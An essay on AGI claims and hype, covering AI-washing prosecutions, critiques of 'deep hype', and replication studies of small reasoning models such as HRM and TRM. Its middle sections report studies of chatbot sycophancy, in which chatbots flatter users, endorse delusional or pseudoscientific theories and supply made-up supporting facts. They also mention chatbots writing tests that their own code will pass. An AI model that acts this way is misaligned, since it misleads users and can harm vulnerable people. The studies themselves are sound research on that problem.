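A little-known founder who predicts that AGI is near has a small chance of fame and very little to lose. Suppose ten such founders each name a different year from 2027 to 2036. If AGI arrives in one of those years, one founder will have been exactly right, even if all ten guessed. Journalists will want to know how that founder did it, and few of them will look up the other nine. Someone who correctly predicts that AGI is fifty years away won't get credit until it arrives.

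Being wrong does hurt famous people's reputations somewhat. Writers still quote Simon's forecast more than sixty years later, and critics still bring up Yudkowsky's early plans. But the harm can be modest. Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, two years before his deadline, when nobody was close to building the machine he had predicted.

Much of the harm from empty claims about AGI falls on investors, who lose money, and on honest founders, who find it harder to raise any. When Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, announced charges in an AI fraud case in 2025, he argued that such deception takes capital away from legitimate startups and makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. If he is right, empty claims about AGI also make it harder for people with good designs to be taken seriously.

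### When AI claims end up in court

"AI washing" means overstating how much a product or company uses AI, as "greenwashing" means overstating how much it helps the environment. Fortune (2024) reported the SEC's first two AI-washing cases in March of that year. Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto, had claimed that it used AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big". Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

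Individuals have faced heavier penalties. Kubient, an advertising company, sold software that was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts. When it first sold shares to the public, it told investors that the software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

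Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases without human help. The US Attorney's Office in Manhattan alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes his case as the first of its kind to head for trial instead of a settlement, so it may show how far the law applies to such claims.

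Private lawsuits are becoming more common too. Shareholders filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. According to Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), the number is rising because markets reward companies for talking about AI, and when a share price falls, lawyers compare what the company promised with what it delivered.

None of the AI cases in Quinn Emanuel's survey is about AGI. They concern what a product could do at the time, which investigators can check. The closest to an AGI case is the SEC's August 2026 action against GenesisAI and Cheishvili, but the term does not appear in the complaint. The SEC alleged that they had been negligent in three ways. They had forecast annual revenue of up to $250 million by 2024, when the company took in about $40,000 that year, mostly from a bulk email tool. They had raised the company's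 stated value from $7.5 million to $204 million, using figures that Cheishvili had worked out himself from companies much further ahead. And they had advertised more than 25 "partnerships" that were only non-binding memoranda.

Cheishvili and the company settled without admitting the allegations. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), he agreed, subject to court approval, to pay back $50,000 with about $9,000 in interest and to pay a $50,000 penalty. The total is about 2% of what the company had raised. If the company had been worth $204 million, his shares would presumably have made him rich.

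American law helps explain why regulators left GenesisAI's AGI claim alone. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, the Daily Journal reports, a court dismissed a suit by investors over statements about self-driving cars. The court treated projected launch dates as forward-looking statements, which a legal "safe harbor" can protect, and words such as "superhuman" as vague corporate optimism that investors cannot sue over. By the same reasoning, "AGI by 2030" would count as a forward-looking statement and "the future of AI" as corporate optimism. GenesisAI had also hedged its claim with phrases such as "we believe" and "potentially".

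Such phrases do not protect every claim. GenesisAI warned that its revenue forecast was not guaranteed, but the SEC still objected because the company had no customer commitments to base it on. In principle, a regulator could also object that an AGI date has no reasonable basis. But lawyers know what counts as a reasonable basis for a revenue forecast, while experts do not agree on what would count as one for an AGI date. GenesisAI also claimed that letting AI programs learn from one another improved their quality by up to 70%. That claim was much easier to test, but the SEC did not charge the company over it either.

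Regulators may go further. David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, said in October 2026 that his staff were examining what AI companies tell investors. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) also reports that SEC staff wrote in 2024 that they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. For now, the best-known lawsuit about an AGI company has been about its structure. Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its commitment to operate as a charity and asked for $150 billion in damages, but the court dismissed the case because he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

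### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves offers a broader explanation of why claims about AGI last so long. Ordinary hype about a particular product or breakthrough persuades investors to act before an opportunity closes, and it often ends in disappointment within a few years. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and disappointment can always be postponed. Claims also last longer when the technology has no definite purpose. Insulin had a definite purpose, so a failure would have been obvious, but AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so its promoters can replace one promise with another.

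*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep promises about AGI open-ended. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Promoters respond to these uncertainties with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that they present with the authority of science in blog posts, technical papers and public hearings. These fictions are easier to produce than facts, and they attract money and attention, which make the imagined future look more certain and so attract more of both. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that people define AGI in whatever way suits their economic arrangements.

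The account fits some claims well. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean from about five years to 25. But several of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves quotes are not set far ahead. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AGI could come as early as 2026, and in 2011 Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028. These forecasts are hard to disprove more because of their wording than their dates. Amodei added that AGI might take much longer, and a single result can't show that a forecaster who gave even odds was wrong.

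Another difficulty is that Belsunces Gonçalves counts both hopes and fears as hype. On this account, Altman attracts investors by promising abundance and looks like a responsible guardian when he warns of disaster. Both may be true, but it is hard to think of anything a believer in AGI could say that would count against the theory. The paper is a theoretical reading of chosen statements, and it does not compare AGI with technologies whose early promoters made equally grand promises and turned out to be right. It also describes AGI as almost entirely speculative, though it concedes that scaling research and the success of ChatGPT gave people some real evidence. That evidence is much stronger now than it was in August 2025.

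### The comparison with conspiracy theories

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2025), Will Douglas Heaven called a machine that is cleverer than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". He argued that anyone who sees this will start to notice parallels with conspiracy thinking.

Conspiracy theorists can usually explain away a failed prediction, and so could people who believed in an AGI design. The last year of Goertzel's countdown passed without AGI, and Murray announced a new breakthrough each time he improved his program. In both cases, people kept believing after the predicted date had passed.

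Heaven's comparison of belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory is weaker in other respects. Conspiracy theorists normally claim that a group is secretly causing events and hiding the evidence, whereas AGI companies announce their goal and compete to show off their progress. Outsiders can also test the companies' products, and the scores have risen quickly. Someone can hold a true belief the way a conspiracy theorist would, by refusing to consider evidence against it, so the comparison is more useful for judging how people believe in AGI than whether it will come.

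### Does a motive make a claim false?

Many people who make these claims seem sincere. Murray gave his program away, and Yudkowsky publicly withdrew his claim to know how to build an AGI. At OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" People who only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to do this in the office.

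Some people also warn against the technology they helped to create. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave up a prominent job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, although he was 75 and already thinking of retiring. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up. They may well have had that effect, since warning that a product could end the world also makes it sound powerful, but this does not show that they were insincere. A warning is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives something up to make it, but sincere people can still be wrong about AGI.

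A person's motive for making a claim can make it weaker evidence without making it false. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is close to AGI. The founder, who needs money, would say the company was close 95% of the time if this were true and 90% of the time if it were not. Hearing the founder say so should raise the investor's estimate only to about 21%. If an engineer with nothing to gain would say it 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not, hearing it from the engineer should raise the estimate to about 64%. The founder's statement is almost no evidence that the company is close to AGI, but the investor would also be wrong to conclude from the founder's motive that the company must be far from it.

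The same applies to sceptics, who may have books to sell or a rival method to defend. In either case, the remedy is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. According to prosecutors, Nate had a dashboard that showed how many purchases its software actually completed, and Saniger restricted access to it, calling the figures a trade secret. An investor who insisted on seeing it would not have had to guess at his motives.

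## How have chatbots changed these claims?

In 2003, anyone with a theory of intelligence had to find people willing to read it. Murray posted his to newsgroups, where David Held told him that it explained and predicted nothing. Today an inventor's first reader is often a chatbot, which replies within seconds and usually praises the theory. It can also add things that amateur theories used to lack, such as technical terms, equations and a program that runs.

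Suppose a man suspects that a mind is a set of patterns that notice other patterns. He describes the idea to a chatbot, which names it "recursive pattern coherence" and offers a formula that multiplies the number of patterns by how well they fit together. When he asks for a program, the chatbot writes one that prints a coherence score of 0.87. The score measures nothing, because it depends entirely on numbers the chatbot chose, but the idea now has a name, a formula and a result. The chatbot calls it a possible breakthrough, and the next day he returns more confident, with a bigger claim. The chatbot supplies terms and formulas for that too, as LLMs seem to have done for Prothean Systems.

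Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and praise them, regardless of the merits of what they say. It arises partly because developers usually adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them.

### What happened in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or take decisions away from them. To protect privacy, they used LLMs to rate the conversations, sort similar ones into clusters and summarise each cluster. In one cluster, Claude endorsed users' supposed breakthroughs over 15 to 60 exchanges per conversation. This cluster was rated "moderate", the level for conversations in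 which a chatbot validates questionable beliefs. The "severe" level, for confirming delusional beliefs or making up information, applied to 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300.

Claude misled people much more often by endorsing what they already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In most of these conversations, the beliefs became more elaborate over time. Users seem to like this, since rated conversations with at least moderate potential for harm got more approval than average. The LLM's severity ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard because the scale has only four levels.

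*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers far fewer people in much more detail. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey the researchers advertised publicly and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences, and a few were referred by journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

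Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. An LLM labelled every message and classed 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Conversations tended to go on longer after such messages, but the messages may not have caused this, because an excited user might both attract more praise and keep typing. The LLM agreed with the majority of human raters on about 78% of sampled labels, so the percentages are approximate.

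Because of how the researchers chose the participants, the 37.5% describes conversations that went badly wrong, not how often chatbots flatter ordinary users. The logs also cannot show what these people would have believed without a chatbot. But a related analysis, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), suggests that the chatbots took an active part in the delusions. They endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% for the people. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other also fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbots had no influence on the people.

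Most of these chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how other models would behave by giving each one parts of the real conversations, up to one of the user's messages. The model wrote the next reply, and another LLM scored it. The table shows how often models ascribed grand significance to the user in passages that the researchers picked because the original chatbot had done so.

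| Model | Replies ascribing grand significance |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 did this about a seventh as often as GPT-4o, so developers can reduce the problem. But GPT-4o did it more than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so a newer model is not always less flattering. GPT-4o also scored much lower in the replay than the original chatbots, most of which were versions of GPT-4o. One reason is that the researchers had picked passages in which the originals were at their worst. Another may be that the originals could remember earlier conversations, which the replay left out, in which case the table understates the problem.

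### How agreement misleads a careful person

Researchers cannot use chat logs to separate the chatbot's effect from what users brought to the conversation. They tried to isolate that effect in two papers from February 2026, one with an experiment and the other with a mathematical model.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers with the help of a chatbot. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

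The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later examples. When it showed even numbers from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With a chatbot given no special instructions, 5.9% did, close to the 8.4% among people whose chatbot was told to pick examples that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points with the uninstructed chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random numbers. The random numbers mainly helped people see that they were wrong, since seven in ten still did not find the rule.

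Compliments may matter less than the choice of evidence. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of participants in that group found the rule. Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically why examples picked to fit a guess carry no information about whether it is right: they will look the same either way. But someone who takes them for a fair sample will count each one as support. The experiment was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake, and people may respond differently when the guess is a theory they have worked on for months.

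Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined whether better reasoning would protect people. The user in their model follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to change a belief in response to evidence. Their own example is about vaccines, but the model also fits a woman who wonders whether her theory of intelligence is right. Suppose that the theory is wrong and that she starts by giving it an even chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

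1. She tells the chatbot what she thinks. If she is 70% confident in the theory, there is a 70% chance that she says it is right.
2. The chatbot obtains two facts. Because the theory is wrong, each fact has a 60% chance of counting against it and a 40% chance of counting in its favour. If the theory were right, it would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, even if that means making it up.
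4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial. A fact in the theory's favour multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5.

Once she has heard 12 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, she puts the odds at about 130 to 1 in favour of the false theory, which makes her more than 99% sure of it. A sycophantic chatbot can make her this confident because each favourable report makes her more likely to defend the theory in the next round, and the chatbot is then more likely to support it again.

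Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of a false claim. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half did, because the outcome depended on which opinion they happened to express first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, clearly more users became that sure than with an impartial chatbot.

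Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the woman says her theory is right, a chatbot restricted to true facts can still support her if at least one of its two facts is favourable. That happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), whereas an impartial chatbot would report a favourable fact only 40% of the time. She can therefore form a false belief even if everything the chatbot tells her is true.

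Warning users helped more. In another version of the model, the woman knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies. Far fewer of these users became confident in a falsehood, but there were still more than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that level, the sycophancy became easier to detect. The remaining risk is small, because the laws of probability imply that a perfect reasoner who starts at even odds and understands how the chatbot might behave will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. So the paper's ideal reasoners become confident in falsehoods mainly when they wrongly trust the chatbot. The model also gives them no other source of information, whereas a real inventor can run an experiment and see a result that the chatbot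 did not select.

### Checks for a supposed breakthrough

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) gives advice, centred on experiments, to people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. The post appeared in September 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its warning signs include a long conversation, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, and words like "recursive", "fractal", "quantum" and "emergent". Another is a chatbot telling its user that being sceptical shows the idea is valid.

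The first check takes a few minutes. The inventor opens a leading LLM that has no record of the earlier conversations and gives it a document describing the idea. The post supplies a prompt that asks whether the work is valid and new and whether its mathematics is correct, without revealing that the inventor wrote the document. Inventors should decide before seeing the answer how much weight to give it. They should not take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them to dismiss it.

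This removes the stated opinion that a sycophantic chatbot would tend to support. The second LLM can still be wrong or too favorable, so its criticism is better evidence than its praise.

The second check, which takes more work, is to state a specific, measurable hypothesis, design an experiment that could show it to be false, and publish the prediction before running the experiment. For example, the inventor of a new learning method might predict that it will solve at least 30 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, when a standard method solves ten. Only an idea that passes both checks is ready for the third step, which is to write it up as briefly and clearly as possible and politely ask other people for comments.

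A commenter objected that a lot of good science involves no hypothesis or no experiment. The commenter preferred to ask whether inventors know the current state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. The post does make one exception, for pure mathematics, where the second check "doesn't quite apply". It also rejects dismissing an idea just because an LLM was involved.

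### More submissions than people can read

Equations, code and fluent prose used to take time to write, so a long technical document was evidence that its author had worked on it. Murray spent years on his small program. A chatbot can help someone produce something that looks more impressive in an afternoon, and moderators have to deal with the results.

LessWrong moderator Raemon writes in *Raemon's Shortform* that the forum gets 10 to 20 new users a day who describe discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to LLMs. Most of these posts are about a chatbot that has supposedly become aware, rather than a design for AGI, but moderators have to review both kinds of post from new users.

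By late March 2025 LessWrong had told its users not to post LLM text with little or no editing. They had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the post and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. Stricter rules introduced in 2026 require authors to put text that an LLM wrote or heavily edited in a marked block, though they may still use LLMs for research if they write the words themselves. Software rejects posts that look too much like unmarked LLM text, even from established users, and first-time users may include almost no LLM text. The moderators say readers want to know what the author believes. An author may disagree with a sentence they did not write, or be unable to defend it.

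Relying on authors to be honest about their use of LLMs has not worked well everywhere. The Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers, asked authors to disclose it, but some posted low-effort LLM text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July, EA Forum (2026) announced that software would label such posts automatically. SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, went further. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, including theories about AI's future, to relieve its moderators and give it time to write a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

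None of these rules depends on whether a submission is correct. Moderators sort by subject or by who wrote the words because that is much quicker than judging the ideas. A detector can reject a good idea worded by a chatbot and let through a bad one written by a person.

Expert reviewers make mistakes too. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the mathematician Peter Woit describes a paper that *Physics Letters B* published, based on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim later concluded that it was wrong, and he expects more papers like it to get through peer review "because they look technically correct".

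### Why a computer can check a proof but not a theory of intelligence

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and many of the proofs came in a form that a computer can check. AI authorship is therefore no longer a sign that a claim is worthless. A mathematics editor who rejected everything written by an LLM would now turn down important results.

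To have a program such as Lean check a proof, its author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in the program's formal language. Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what came before, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, an amateur or an LLM, and however much a chatbot praised the idea.

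People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author claims. Suppose someone announces a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version covers only numbers up to a million. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the announcement would still be wrong. To catch the mismatch, a mathematician has to read the theorem and its definitions but not the whole proof, which may be hundreds of pages long.

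Requiring formal proofs saves reviewers a lot of work when most submissions are wrong. If an editor receives 1,000 proofs, only one of which is correct, and an expert needs two hours to judge each, finding the correct one could take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If the proofs were formal, a computer could reject nearly all the wrong ones overnight.

A theory of general intelligence usually leads to a claim such as "a machine built this way will be able to learn anything a person can". Lean cannot check this claim because nobody has stated it formally, and researchers do not even agree on what counts as AGI. Even with a precise definition, Lean could not check it, because the claim is about how a machine will behave in the real world, and no set of axioms describes that world well enough to deduce the answer.

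A computer can check some parts of such a theory. It could check Hutter's proofs about AIXI, for example, but not how a real machine would behave. An LLM could also add a correct, fully checked theorem to an otherwise empty theory, which would make the theory look better but no more likely to work. Running the inventor's program shows little on its own. McDermott's UNDERSTAND loop ran too, and a chatbot that writes a program can also write tests that the program will pass.

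LLMs have made both proofs and theories of intelligence much easier to produce, but only proofs have become much easier to check. Someone with a theory of intelligence still needs a patient expert to check it, or a program that other people can try on tasks they choose.

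## How do researchers test a claim of a cheap route to AGI?

Researchers have a fairly standard way to check an inventor's program if other people can run it. They establish exactly what the inventor claims, get the code, or at least access to the system, and run it on tasks its makers have never seen. If it does well, they compare it with an ordinary system of the same size and remove its parts one at a time to see which ones matter. They also add up the full cost and check whether the result carries over to other kinds of task. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, ran most of these checks on a small model from Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company whose founders expect to be the first to reach AGI.

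### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) on 8 June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, while large LLMs have hundreds of billions. Sapient based the design on the idea that the brain works at several speeds. One part of the model plans slowly, another works quickly on the details, and they take turns updating a shared set of numbers. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, after training on only about 1,000 tasks. Posts about it on X drew more than four million views, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

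Researchers have to check the score separately from the explanation for it, because the model might solve 41% of the puzzles for reasons that have little to do with its hierarchy. Sapient also presented HRM as a step towards general-purpose reasoning, which a puzzle score alone could not show.

Sapient had released its code, so getting access was easy. The blog post *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model* describes how one person reran the trained model, with about half an hour of preparation and another half an hour to run it. The model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, as Sapient had reported, but 0% on ARC-AGI-2, where Sapient had reported 5%. Many of its wrong answers on ARC-AGI-2 were nearly right, but a puzzle counts as solved only if every square is correct.

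The rerun used public puzzles, which a developer can fit a system to, deliberately or not. ARC Prize therefore also keeps a hidden set that it has never put online. Developers train on one public set and measure their progress on another, and ARC Prize then runs selected systems on the hidden set. To qualify, a system like HRM must be open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize calls the hidden set "semi-private" because when it tests a commercial model, the puzzles pass through the company's computers and may not stay secret.

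HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize thought 32% was impressive for such a small model. If Sapient had fitted the model to the public puzzles, the score could have fallen to 10% or less. The nine-point drop from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was on the high side of normal, but ARC Prize had never matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty. Luck also matters with only 100 puzzles: a system that solves 41% of such puzzles in the long run would solve 32 or fewer out of 100 about one time in 25. The 2% on ARC-AGI-2 amounts to two or three of 120 puzzles, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

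### Which part did the work?

ARC Prize then tested the explanation by replacing HRM with an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs. The transformer had the same number of parameters, and nothing else was changed. It scored within about five points of HRM without being tuned for the task. HRM also does more computation than a transformer of the same size, which may explain some of the gap.

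If the hierarchy contributed so little, something else must have produced the score. Researchers look for it with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure how much that part contributed. One candidate was a loop around the whole model, in which HRM produces an answer, then determines whether to stop or feed the answer back in for another pass. Another was Sapient's use of up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, made by rotating it, flipping it or swapping its colours. HRM trained on these versions, solved each one separately and chose its final answer by majority vote.

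| What ARC Prize changed | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer in place of the hierarchical model | Within about 5 points |
| Two passes through the loop instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubled |
| A fixed 16 passes instead of letting the model decide when to stop | Within a few points |
| 300 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Almost unchanged |
| Training only on examples from the evaluation puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

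The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with many passes scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer. Sapient had said little in its paper about this loop, which resembles an older design called the Universal Transformer.

The last row of the table needs explanation. Sapient had trained HRM on the solved examples that come before each evaluation puzzle's test grid, as well as on hundreds of other puzzles. This was fair, because the model never saw the answers to the test grids and anyone solving a puzzle is supposed to study its examples. But when ARC Prize removed the other puzzles from the training data, the model kept about three quarters of its score. It had mostly worked out a separate rule for each puzzle and learned little about puzzles in general.

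Ablations can mislead when two parts of a system can do each other's job. Removing either one will make little difference, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. ARC Prize partly guarded against this by testing the transformer with different numbers of passes. It found no difference between the two models at one pass, and a gap at higher numbers that narrowed as the passes increased. It also published its code so that Sapient or anyone else could repeat the experiments.

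### What it cost and where it works

A small model is not always cheap to use. HRM has to train on the puzzles it will solve, so ARC Prize's run on 100 puzzles took more than nine hours and cost $148.50, or about $1.48 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM cost $1.68 a puzzle, about eight times as much as the winning entry in that year's public competition, which scored far higher. The full cost also includes salaries and failed experiments behind the final design, but inventors seldom publish those figures.

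ARC Prize also found that HRM can't solve a puzzle it wasn't trained on. When the model answers, it receives the test grid and the puzzle's code number, but not the solved examples, so it relies on the rule it learned for that number during training. Someone must therefore retrain HRM before it can attempt a new puzzle, whereas a person can start at once. *How to Train Your HRM* describes the same requirement and looks for ways to shorten the training. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that they had tried giving the model the examples directly, and that this worked well with larger collections of puzzles but less well with one as small as ARC.

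Sapient's result was real, but its explanation of the result was mostly wrong, and it had no evidence about general intelligence. Its model could also solve hard Sudoku puzzles and find its way through mazes, but only after training for each task.

### A smaller model and a smaller claim

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has 7 million parameters, about a quarter as many as HRM. She dropped HRM's hierarchy and its comparison with the brain, kept the repeated revision, and used a single network with two layers. She reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize measured 40% and about 6% on its hidden puzzles for the same two tests.

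Another researcher, Jolicoeur-Martineau, removed the hierarchy and the score went up, which supports ARC Prize's diagnosis of HRM better than any single ablation. She claimed only what she had tested, which was that a very small network could beat several well-known LLMs on these puzzles. She did not present it as a route to AGI, and she admitted that she had no theory to explain why repeated revision worked better than a larger network.

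Even when a claim is modest, researchers can still ask where the score comes from. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took the copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used for verification and asked how much of its score came from the design, how much from extra computing when it answers and how much from knowledge specific to the puzzles. Like HRM, TRM benefits from solving many altered copies of a puzzle and taking a vote among the answers. A cheap model can also get a real, and even useful, result without being general. TRM could only fill in grids, while the LLMs it beat could also write programs, translate letters and answer questions about history.

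### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

Some announcements give researchers much less to examine. In December 2025, Integral AI, founded by former Google researchers Jad Tarifi and Nima Asgharbeygi, announced that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company said that the model's architecture mirrored the layers of the human neocortex and that robots had learned new skills in the real world without supervision. Its press release mentioned an interactive "sandbox" for showing the model to the public, but included no scores and no reference to a paper or code.

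The word "capable" makes the claim ambiguous. The same release described the model as still in its infancy, so Integral AI may have meant that it had built an AGI or that it had built something that might become one. The company also wrote its own test for AGI. A system must teach itself new skills in unfamiliar areas, safely and reliably, without existing data or human help, and use no more energy than a person would need to learn the same skill. A robot that taught itself to fold towels, stack cups and open doors might pass, depending on what counts as unfamiliar, but few people would call it an AGI.

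An outsider could at least measure the energy requirement. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a person who takes ten hours to learn a skill uses about 0.2 kilowatt-hours of brain energy. An AI chip that draws 700 watts would use that much in 17 minutes. Integral AI could have named one skill and published the robot's learning time, energy use and number of failed attempts. Safety is harder to establish, because a hundred trials without an accident don't rule out one in the next thousand.

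Commentators had only the company's account to go on, and they disagreed. RoboHorizon, in *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025), greeted the claim with "Another week, another breathless announcement". Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, called it a credible claim that AGI, or at least its foundation, might have arrived. He had interviewed Tarifi and found him impressive, but an interview tests the founder rather than the model. The sandbox would be better evidence if outsiders could run their own tasks in it and record every failure.

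### Subquadratic's thousandfold saving

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, claimed to have removed one of the main costs of running LLMs. It did not claim to have AGI, but removing that cost would matter a great deal to anyone who expects scaling to lead to AGI. In *Introducing SubQ*, Dangel (2026), then the company's chief executive, announced a model whose design cut the computing needed for attention "by almost 1,000x" for texts of 12 million tokens.

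An LLM divides text into fragments called tokens, which are often whole words. In a step called attention, it compares tokens to work out how they are related. The standard method, dense attention, compares every token with every other, so twice as much text needs four times as many comparisons. A text of 12 million tokens needs about 144 trillion. Sparse attention makes only the comparisons that are likely to matter, but it needs a way to select them, and a selector that scores every pair makes as many comparisons as dense attention. Subquadratic said it had found a selection method whose computation grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

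Outsiders could check very little of this in May, because the company offered access only through a private test programme. *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model* reports that the company had published three benchmark results, each from a single run, on the kinds of task the model was designed for. On one of them, a research version scored 83 but the version meant for customers scored 65.9. Alex Whedon, then the chief technology officer, confirmed that the company had started from another developer's open model. Critics pointed to Magic.dev, which had announced a similar thousandfold efficiency gain in 2024 and raised about $500 million. By early 2026, nobody outside Magic.dev seemed to be using its model. *A startup claims it broke through a bottleneck that's holding back LLMs* (2026) quotes Dan McAteer, an AI engineer, who wrote that SubQ was either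 the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or "AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company whose machines did not work.

In June the company published *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, by Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues, which gave the saving at several lengths. Compared with dense attention, the new method needed 2.1 times less computing at 32,000 tokens, 8 times less at 128,000 and 64.5 times less at a million. The saving grows in proportion to length, so it should be about 770 times at 12 million tokens. The report also said that the model compares 0.13% of token pairs at that length, or about one in 770, which agrees with that estimate. The headline figure of "almost 1,000x" was therefore rounded up generously.

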